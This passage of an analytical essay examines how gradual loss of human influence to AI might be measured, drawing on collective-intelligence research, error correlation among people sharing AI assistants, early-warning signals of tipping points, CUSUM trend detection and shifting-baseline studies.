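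However, 38% of people who were online almost constantly got full marks in the quiz, compared with 6% of those online once a day or less. The most active Facebook users were also the most likely to know about the filter. These comparisons don't rule out habituation, because heavy users may know more to begin with and still pay less attention each year. Only repeated surveys of the same people could show whether their attention declines.

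People tend to stop applying the word "AI" to technology that has become ordinary, so a drop in the share who say they use AI might only reflect a change in vocabulary. The right answers to quiz questions can also change. Pew's quiz counted product reviews from other customers as an example without AI, which was reasonable in 2022, but a respondent who has since read reviews written by chatbots could fairly disagree. Questions that ask what a system does, like the one about Sarah's post, largely avoid both problems.

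Pew is well placed to look for habituation because its panel keeps many of the same members for years. It could ask them the same practical questions annually and compare the answers with their browsing records. The main risk is that annual questions about hidden AI will lead members to start looking for it, making them less representative of the public.

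## Measures of how well groups reason together

Even if everyone recognised AI's part in decisions about them, they would still have to work out together whether it mattered and what to do. V-Dem's experts judge a country's public debate from the outside. Psychologists have tried to measure group reasoning more directly by giving groups a set of tasks and scoring the results, much as an intelligence test does for individuals. A separate statistical approach treats each person's judgement as a measurement and calculates how much a crowd gains from having many judgements.

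### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor of intelligence, g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor, which they named c, in groups.

In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, agreed on moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Afterwards each group played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

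Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. Factor analysis estimates hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for only 18%. With five unrelated tasks, the first factor would still account for about 20%, since each task supplies a fifth of the variation. If all five tasks correlated at 0.28, it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%, so the observed 43% reflects only modest correlations. Woolley and colleagues put the figure at 31% using a stricter calculation that counts only the variation the tasks share.

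A group's c score predicted its checkers result fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), while its members' average intelligence did not predict it significantly (0.18). With 40 groups, however, the true correlation for average intelligence could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. In the second study the two correlations were closer, at 0.28 for c and 0.18 for average intelligence.

Groups tended to have a higher c when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when no one dominated the conversation, and when a larger share of the members were women. Women's better scores on the emotion test mostly explained the link between c and the share of women.

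*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' individual skill and then its composition.

### The dispute over whether it exists

Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that the factor explains little of the variation in many of the tasks. In the first 2010 study, it accounts for about half of the variation in group typing and visual puzzles, but only 10% in brainstorming and 13% in moral reasoning, which is probably the task most like a public debate.

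They also suspected that groups that weren't trying had inflated the correlations. A few such groups could be enough. Suppose results on different tasks are unrelated, except that four groups in 40 make no effort and score two standard deviations lower on everything. The tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, nearly the figure that Woolley and colleagues observed. These groups would presumably lose at checkers too, so the score would also predict results on the final task.

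Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) reply in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support this explanation, though they agree that the measures need improving. The original study is also some evidence against it, because groups' motivation did not predict c.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, argue that c is mostly the members' own intelligence. In their three new studies with 312 people, individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, according to a forum summary of the paper. Neither turn-taking nor the share of women had a significant effect. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Some of the group tasks in these studies closely resembled IQ test items, which individual IQ would naturally predict better than it predicts joint typing.

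The most useful outside review is *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021). Across 857 groups, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, which is about 7% of the variation. Average IQ correlated at only 0.06, though older reviews of group performance had put that figure at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably. Woolley's collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. On this record, I would not treat c as an established property of groups, though something about how people work together does seem to affect their results.

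Whether a single factor appears may also depend on the type of problem. *High-performing teams* describes an analysis that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks involving conflict, planning or creativity. Even researchers who defend c have moved towards a more detailed model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) find that a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning under a general factor fits the data from the 1,356 groups better than the alternatives they tried.

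Whether software should decide benefit claims is a badly structured question, and answering it also takes knowledge that discussion may not supply. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, had 105 pairs of students answer questions alone and then together. On arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, scores rose from 48% to 70%, but on Australian geography they rose only from 71% to 75%. A student who sees the trick in an arithmetic problem can demonstrate it to her partner. If neither knows which of two states has more people, talking won't help much. (Some of the gain in arithmetic may simply have come from a second try.)

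### From five people to fifty million

The studies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed used groups of two to six, in which everyone can hear everyone else. This is impossible in a country. If 50 million adults each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last 95 years. People in a country instead reason together through newspapers, parties, courts and committees. If any of these fails, the country could be badly informed even if its small groups reason very well.

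A researcher could test a random sample of small groups in every country and compare the averages. The averages might indicate how well juries or local councils reason. They would not change if the government closed every newspaper, because the experimenter gives each group a problem and the information needed to solve it. A society has to notice its problems for itself, including when its officials have stopped exercising judgement.

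Researchers also cannot assume that a country has a general factor just because groups do. To find one, they would have to give many countries the same varied set of problems and check whether those that handled one well also handled the others well. India's record suggests they might not, since its press was good at exposing famine but poor at dealing with chronic hunger.

### When a crowd is better than its members

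The mathematics of averaging applies to groups of any size. In *The Difference* (2007), Scott Page, an American social scientist, popularised an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean estimate. Suppose three residents estimate what share of planning applications their council's software effectively decides, and the true figure is 40%.

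| | Estimates (%) | Mean | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each resident alone | 20, 35, 50 | 35 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| After all consult one assistant | 28, 31, 34 | 31 | 87 | 6 | 81 |
| Alone, with a fourth resident | 20, 35, 50, 95 | 50 | 887.5 | 787.5 | 100 |

In the middle row, an AI assistant has told all three residents that the answer is 30%, and each has moved four fifths of the way towards it. Their individual squared error has halved on average, so they are right to feel better informed. But the error of the group's mean has more than tripled, because mistakes that used to cancel out are now in the same direction. It is much harder for an assistant to help the group than to help a typical resident, because it generally has to be more accurate than the group's average rather than just more accurate than she is.

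The fourth resident's wild guess increases the group's diversity fivefold but makes the group less accurate, so diversity is not good in itself. A crowd needs members whose errors are unrelated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of how to combine answers from many language models, distinguishes this property from the spread in Page's theorem. The weights its method learned to give each model correlated with the independence of the model's errors (0.48) and almost not at all with its accuracy.

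The value of independence can be calculated. If n people's errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors of n people each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average estimate has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With independent errors, the variance would be σ² / n, so the crowd is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. The same formula applies to a panel of experts.

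| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between people's errors, r, is 0.1, the average of a thousand people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. The same is true for a million people, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 in a large country reduces that number by nine tenths, although any two citizens would still seem to disagree almost as much as before. The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If everybody is always ten points too low, the average is also ten points too low, however many people contribute.

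### Measuring independence

The effective number of independent judges is a possible indicator of collective epistemic capacity. It is unusually useful for tracking AI's influence because it would fall if people came to rely on the same AI systems, even if nobody had recorded that influence. Researchers could measure it on ordinary subjects with known answers, such as crime or unemployment, and there are at least three sources of data for it.

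The simplest is a survey that asks many people to estimate official figures. Each question has an average error, which everyone shares, and individual errors scattered around it:

r = variance of the average errors / (variance of the average errors + variance of individual errors around them)

If average errors have a standard deviation of 6 points across questions, and individuals' errors have a standard deviation of 18 points around each average, then r is 36 / (36 + 324), or 0.1. But people can err together without sharing a source, for instance because they move uncertain guesses towards 50%. Researchers would need to subtract the effect of this tendency first, or track changes in r while keeping the questions similar.

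For news, one can count sources instead of errors. Suppose 40 outlets report that a ministry has adopted an AI system, but 30 rewrite one news agency's report, five rewrite another's, and five rewrite the ministry's press release. The effective number of sources is 1 / (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), or about 1.7. To calculate this, somebody has to trace each story to its origin. A program that compared only the wording would miss much of the shared sourcing, because a language model can turn one report into 40 articles that hardly share a phrase.

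In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for future events, which can later be checked against what happened. Organisers usually mark each forecast with a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

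In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to compare human forecasters with three language models, all since superseded, from different companies. The site's combined human forecast scored 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research gives for people.

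The contrast is probably exaggerated. Any two forecasters' errors include the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, so a high correlation between their errors doesn't by itself show that they think alike. For example, two people who say 50% before every coin toss will make identical errors, a correlation of 1, even if they never consulted each other or anything else. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual humans on the same 568 questions.

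Spiro also looked for signs of the models' influence on people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The remaining effect was 2.3% of the distance to the models' answer (margin of error −2.7% to 7.3%), and the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect that small. The "after" readings were taken from early February 2023 onwards, in many cases perhaps only weeks after the launch, so the study is weak evidence about forecasters who have since had years to get used to AI.

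Metaculus users are skilled volunteers, so to measure a country's capacity, organisers would have to put the questions to a random sample of citizens every year. The questions would need checkable answers, such as "What share of firms will report using AI next July?", for which the US Census Bureau publishes the figure, rather than "Will people have less influence over government?" Citizens might also copy their forecasts from an AI assistant, which could make them more accurate but less independent, so a tournament should report both accuracy and independence.

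### Whether shared assistants make people think alike

Concern that AI makes people's ideas more alike grew out of 2024 studies of creative work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites findings that essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4, and that readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative although the stories resembled each other more. In a 2025 reanalysis of a toy-invention experiment, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. This was the most extreme result among several tasks. The review also cites a study of 52,000 chess players, who improved individually after using AI analysis but converged on similar openings.

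In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as more of a population adopts the same AI. They collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks under several arrangements. One task asked for hypotheses about why the stars were disappearing one by one. With AI, answers were better on average but generally less varied. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, and less when a person wrote the draft or edited the final version.

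They measure variety as the average dissimilarity of two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, both answers may come from non-users (with dissimilarity H), both from users (A), or one from each (M):

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

On this curve, a yearly measurement of diversity could look reassuring for most of the period in which people are adopting the AI, so it might not give an early warning. With invented values of 0.6 for H, 0.2 for A and 0.55 for M, diversity falls only from 0.60 to 0.56 when the first quarter of the population adopts the AI, but from 0.36 to 0.20 when the last quarter does. If M is larger than H, because the AI's ideas differ from anything people would have thought of, diversity rises at first.

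Using several different AI systems might help. Nguyen and colleagues found that a mixture of models, together with more back-and-forth between person and AI, preserved more variety, but other results suggest that the benefit has limits. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), all three families of models produced a narrower range of metaphors than every group of people tested. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.4. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), removing one cluster of similar judges from a panel reversed 150 of its 319 wrong majority verdicts.

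Most of the human experiments concern stories, toys and metaphors, which have no right answer. People who write similar stories may not make similar mistakes about the world, so there is still little evidence that sharing an assistant makes people's factual errors more correlated. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random half of a survey panel the same assistant, asking everyone to estimate a few dozen official figures, and comparing r between the halves.

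### When AI helps a group

The design of an AI assistant greatly affects how diverse people's ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions produced significantly more diverse ideas than people who received the model's suggestions all at once. Their ideas were also more diverse after the conversation than before it.

AI can also help a group as one more member. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 responders, in which mixed groups of people and language models were more accurate than groups of either alone. The models were individually more accurate and the people more varied, and by Page's theorem both accuracy and variety reduce a group's error. This is consistent with the harm in the example of the three residents,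 where the assistant answered before the residents had settled on their own estimates and so replaced most of what they knew. If they had first written down 20, 35 and 50 and then counted the assistant's 30 as a fourth estimate, the mean would have been 33.75, closer to the truth than the 31 they reached by deferring to it.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested AI as a mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted they would all endorse, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

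If participants' views converge after a mediated discussion, that alone doesn't show whether they learned from each other's reasons, and an index of independence would drop either way. To test for learning, mediated groups could also discuss questions with known answers, where learning would bring their estimates closer to the truth as well as to each other.

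## Detecting slow change in time

A single reading of any measure, including an index of independence, reveals little about a gradual loss of influence. Detecting such a loss requires repeating the measurement for years and judging whether the numbers are changing or just fluctuating. Ecologists and climate scientists have methods for detecting when a system is close to sudden collapse, and factory inspectors have methods for detecting when a machine is slowly slipping out of adjustment. Both are worth examining because Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe a slow decline that people may at some point be unable to reverse.

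### Slow recovery near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small additional change moves a system abruptly into a different state. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for decades and stay clear, then suddenly turn murky and remain so even if the farmers cut back.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that very different systems behave alike as they approach a critical threshold. The forces that pull a system back to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from each small disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down. In the same way, a ball nudged in a shallow bowl rolls back more slowly than one in a steep bowl.

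The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. A planning office could switch off its software for a week every year and record how long the officers took to return to their normal rate of decisions. If they needed one day in 2026 and four in 2030, they would be losing the ability to work without the software, whether or not they were approaching a tipping point.

Nobody can nudge a whole society in this way, but small disturbances happen all the time and leave traces in the data. Suppose a measure is some distance from its usual level. In the simplest model, that distance changes from one period to the next like this:

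next deviation = a × current deviation + random shock

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the system recovers at a negative rate λ and measurements are Δt apart, then a = e^(λΔt), which approaches 1 as recovery slows and λ approaches 0.

The shocks average zero, have variance s² and are unrelated to the current deviation, so the variance of the next deviation is a² times the variance of the current one, plus s². As long as a doesn't change, the variance V settles at a level that reproduces itself:

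V = a²V + s²

V = s² / (1 − a²)

| a | Share of a shock left after five periods | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33s² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96s² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26s² |

The shocks are the same size in every row. The variance grows because the effects of old shocks linger and add up. An analyst looking for an approaching tipping point therefore removes the long-term trend from a series, calculates the autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, and checks whether both are rising.

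### False alarms and silent changes

Variance can also rise because of larger shocks. If a stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size, the variance goes from 1.33s² to 5.33s², slightly more than if a had risen to 0.9. Autocorrelation is a better guide, but measuring it requires a long series. Its standard error is roughly √((1 − a²)/n) for n measurements. With 20 annual surveys and a true value of 0.5, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. Few social surveys have run unchanged for 20 years.

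Most of the evidence for these signals comes from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that selecting systems this way can produce the signals even when no tipping point is approaching. They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept all the conditions constant. In 266 runs the population died out by chance. When they analysed only those runs, many showed rising variance and autocorrelation.

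A healthy population is strongly pulled back to its normal size, so it can fall dangerously low by chance only through several bad periods in quick succession. Such a run looks like high autocorrelation, and the large deviation increases the variance. Anyone who later studies only the populations that collapsed will therefore find "warnings", although at the time each population was still more likely to recover than to die out. A well-known example of this mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, is a Californian case in which the prosecution argued that the accused must be guilty because so few innocent people would match the description. In a large enough city, several innocent people will match, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large deviation can mislead in the same way, even if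 no collapse follows.

The published record on early-warning signals is hard to interpret. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had tried these signals on real data. About 68% reported success, only 3.4% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Social science supplied 12% of the papers and none of the failures, so it has probably not tested its methods very hard. Dakos and colleagues suspect that journals prefer positive results and that many researchers looked for signals only after they knew a tipping point had occurred.

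Results are much worse when researchers include systems that did not collapse. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes. They separated plant plankton from animal plankton, which gave 18 combinations of lake and plankton type, and judged that only four had gone through a true tipping point. Most of the signals predicted change no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing most favorable to the signals. This is discouraging because much of the theory originated in the study of lakes. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results for honey bee colonies.

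A sudden outside shock can make a stable system collapse without warning, and *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological theory, describes a growing number of cases in which the usual indicators are absent. The signals also sometimes appear before smooth and fairly harmless changes, so finding them doesn't prove that a collapse is coming.

For gradual disempowerment, the most important failure of early-warning signals is that a steady drift need not produce one. Suppose the share of decisions that people really make falls by one point a year, and after each disturbance, such as a scandal over a faulty program, it returns to that falling line as quickly as ever. Then a is constant, and so is the variance, s²/(1 − a²). The measured variance would not rise even if an analyst forgot to remove the trend, because a straight line adds the same amount to the variance of every ten-year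 window. People's share could fall from 90% to 10% over 80 years without an early-warning signal.

### Attempts on whole societies

The most ambitious attempt to find critical slowing down in a society uses timber from Pueblo settlements in what is now the south-western United States. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) dates the timber by its tree rings to count the trees felled each year over eight centuries. Building came in waves, and between them communities broke up and people changed their architecture and pottery. The researchers reasoned that unrest or lost confidence would disrupt normal building, and that the disruption would take longer to fade in a fragile society.

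Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers generated 1,000 random series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations and estimated a 0.4% probability that such a set of rises would occur by chance. Variance rose as well. Poor maize harvests alone don't explain the transformations, because equally poor harvests in the middle of a period had led to no upheaval.

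The finding is striking, but it may only reflect how much timber survives. The researchers looked for signals in phases when building was increasing. When few beams survive from each year, chance differences in what survives add noise, which lowers the measured autocorrelation. If the true value is 0.6 and half of the variance is noise, the measured value is 0.3. If more plentiful timber later cuts the noise to a tenth of the variance, the measured value rises to 0.54, although the society is no more fragile than before. The random series would not obviously rule this out. The periods studied had also ended in upheaval, which is the type of selection Boettiger and Hastings warned about.

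Spatial records avoid some of these difficulties. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) uses surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings to compare two areas in the same region. In the 13th century the whole Pueblo population of the Mesa Verde area, probably well over 25,000 people, left. Around Zuni, people stayed and moved from scattered hamlets into large planned towns. Settlements became more unequal in size before both changes, so this signal did not distinguish abandonment from a well-managed reorganisation. Public buildings, whose size was a proxy for the variety of religious and political institutions, became more variable in size only at Mesa Verde. But with two cases, almost any difference between the areas could explain why their outcomes differed.

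Scheffer (2016), in *Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the Stone Age*, discusses a report of similar signals before collapses of Stone Age societies. Modern data are inconclusive. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013) finds rising variance and autocorrelation in social network data before several events, but the researchers knew in advance which events to look at, and they call the prospects for detecting unknown events highly speculative. For stock markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports more variability before crashes but no slowing down, while *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* claims that rapid switching between patterns of influence among European markets preceded shifts. The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues pointed out that markets are an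 especially hard case because traders profit from any predictable pattern until it disappears.

Political systems may not have the stable resting state that the theory assumes. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, used V-Dem's data to trace countries' paths through a two-dimensional map of regime types. They found few regions where regimes tend to settle, and those regions moved over time. Countries' steps also varied so much in size that the average step size appears to have no stable value. If so, the variance in any window depends largely on whether it includes one huge step.

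Another approach replaces variance with a politically meaningful quantity, the fragmentation of opinion. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) simulates people who adopt popular new opinions and never return to old ones. In the model, one dominant idea repeatedly gives way to another, and fragmentation rises beforehand. The paper also examines historical records of political violence in China and the United States, which show that violent events come in clusters. This fits the model but doesn't test whether fragmentation would have predicted any of those events.

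### Adding up small deviations

For a slow drift, a more suitable tool is the cumulative-sum control chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. With an ordinary control chart, an inspector acts when a single measurement is far from its target, typically by three standard errors. With a CUSUM chart, small deviations add up:

new total = old total + measurement − target − allowance (or 0, if that is negative)

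The allowance is a small amount that the inspector subtracts from the total every time, so the total keeps returning to zero when the ups and downs are random. A lasting shift makes the total climb, and the inspector raises the alarm when it passes a limit chosen in advance.

Suppose a town asks its residents every year whether software effectively decides planning applications. The true share who would say yes starts at 20% and rises by half a percentage point a year, and each survey has a standard error of 1.5 points. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard error (0.75 points) and a limit of four standard errors (6 points).

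| Year | True share (%) | Survey result (%) | Result − 20.75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 19.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 20.3 | −0.45 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 2.75 | 5.80 |
| 6 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 1.75 | 7.55 |

This chart raises the alarm in year 6, when the latest result is lower than the one before. No result is close to 24.5%, the level at which an ordinary chart would have raised the alarm, and no two consecutive results differ significantly. If nothing were changing, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 340 surveys.

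That performance depends on knowing the starting share. If the true share were a constant 21.5% but an unlucky first survey set the target at 20%, the total would grow by about 0.75 a year and pass the limit after eight or nine years, even though the share had not changed. A town that wanted to use the method would do well to pay for a large first survey, if possible before the software arrived.

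### How many surveys a trend needs

Analysts who don't have a reliable target can fit a straight line to the results and test whether its slope could really be zero. If each of n annual surveys has standard error σ, the slope has a standard error of

σ / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

With σ = 1.5 and a true slope of 0.5 points a year, the chance of a statistically significant result grows quickly with the number of surveys:

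| Surveys | Standard error of slope | True slope in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 2.16 | 58% |
| 9 | 0.19 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 3.03 | 86% |

A slope is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The town needs at least eight surveys for a typical result to reach that threshold, and with eight it would still miss the trend about four times in ten by chance. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting the trend, it needs ten surveys, which take nine years. By then the true share has moved by 4.5 points.

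The calculation assumes a linear trend, errors that are unrelated from year to year, the same question throughout and a known standard error. If analysts have to estimate the error from the scatter of the results, they need about one more survey. They should also test for a trend only once, because testing every year makes a false positive more likely.

The assumption most likely to fail is that sampling is the only source of error. Answers could also rise in a year with a widely reported AI scandal and fall in a quiet one. If such swings have a standard deviation of two points, the total error is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points, and the town needs 14 surveys instead of ten. Interviewing more people doesn't reduce these swings. Where sampling is the main source of error, halving the wait takes about eight times as many respondents.

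Changing a survey question's wording, as the Census Bureau did with its AI question, can force researchers to start measuring a trend over again unless they run both versions side by side for a while.

### Why people adjust to drift

The choice of baseline also matters. If the town compared each survey with the average of the previous five, a steady rise of half a point a year would always put the new result about 1.5 points above that average, however far the share had moved from 20%. People's sense of what is normal seems to work in much the same way.

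The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave this problem its best-known name in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there, so the total loss over several generations goes unrecorded. His one-page essay relied on anecdotes, such as one about a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets. Tuna had vanished from those waters by the time Pauly wrote.

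Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later found good evidence for the idea. In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), they interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The oldest had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that the large species had once been common.

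Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), trace the syndrome to missing historical data, less contact with nature and less familiarity with it. They think it reinforces itself, because people who expect less of nature tolerate more damage, which leaves the next generation with less nature to experience. Records can interrupt this process, as can older people who pass on what they remember. But memory fades, so someone who lived through a change may still misjudge its size. Officers who have only ever worked with planning software would not remember deciding without it, and once the last of their older colleagues retired, the office would depend on whatever files it had kept.

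People's categories can shift as well as their baselines. David Levari and colleagues tested this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) by showing people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asking whether each was blue. At first, half the dots were blue, but for one group that share gradually fell to 6%. That group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent eliminated it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

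These experiments suggest how surveys could miss the loss of influence. As thorough review by an official becomes rare, people might begin to count a quick glance at the software's recommendation as a human decision. The share of residents who say that officials decide would then hold steady even as officials decided less. The experiments used single sessions and artificial tasks, so it's uncertain how strong the effect would be over years. The possibility is still a good reason to ask residents about specific conduct, such as how many minutes an official spent on a file, rather than whether "a person" decided.

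Frances Moore and colleagues found adjustment on a much larger scale in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 to measure how much people in each US county commented on the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts, but the increase was smaller if the county had had similar temperatures in recent years. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

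With a baseline about five years old, warming of 0.03°C a year always feels like a difference of 0.15°C, which is tiny compared with ordinary weather. Moore and colleagues also found that extreme temperatures continued to make the language of people's posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. Twitter users are not the whole public, and someone may be well aware of climate change without posting about today's heat. Still, the result suggests that counting news stories or complaints can be a misleading way to judge whether a society has noticed a problem, because the count may fall when people stop mentioning a problem that still bothers them.

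### How long recognition took for asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) recounts the histories of hazards that societies were slow to deal with. Two of these histories, combined with other well-documented dates, give rough estimates of detection lag for different audiences. The years in brackets count from the start of exposure.

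| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1879, when large-scale mining began in Canada | 1923, first sale |
| Early specialist warning | 1898 (19 years) | 1925 (2 years) |
| Strong scientific evidence | 1930 for lung scarring (51), 1955 for lung cancer (76) | 1979 for harm to children at low exposure (56) |
| First national limits | 1931 (52 years) | 1973 (50 years) |
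| Ban | 1999 (120 years) | 1996, for road vehicles (73 years) |

In 1898, the factory inspector Lucy Deane warned that asbestos dust had sharp, glass-like particles and was injuring workers. Some of the delay that followed was unavoidable, because asbestos cancers often take decades to appear and nobody could have counted the deaths then. But the British rules of 1931 covered only part of the industry, were poorly enforced, and remained largely unchanged long after Richard Doll showed the risk of lung cancer in 1955. Most of the 44-year delay between his study and the ban had little to do with whether scientists could detect the harm.

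Lead was different because the public heard about it almost at once. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, some of them after violent delirium. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, several places banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would depend on leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger, which is roughly what happened. The public therefore took about one year to recognise the dramatic danger in the factory, but around half a century to recognise the gradual one in the street.

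The public's lag is the hardest to measure, because nobody surveyed opinion on either subject from the beginning. One candidate for the date when the British public recognized the danger of asbestos is 1982, when a television documentary about a dying woman who had worked at an asbestos factory caused an outcry. That would make the public's lag 103 years, but many workers' families had known for much longer. Regulation is also an imperfect sign of recognition. American officials began to restrict lead in petrol six years before the strongest evidence of its effects on children appeared, partly because it ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust.

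Histories like these make the early warnings look clearer than they were. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely, and the facts pointing towards it more relevant, than people who were not told. Deane's report stands out now because she was right. In 1898 it was one of many complaints about dusty trades, and her superiors did not know which would turn out to matter.

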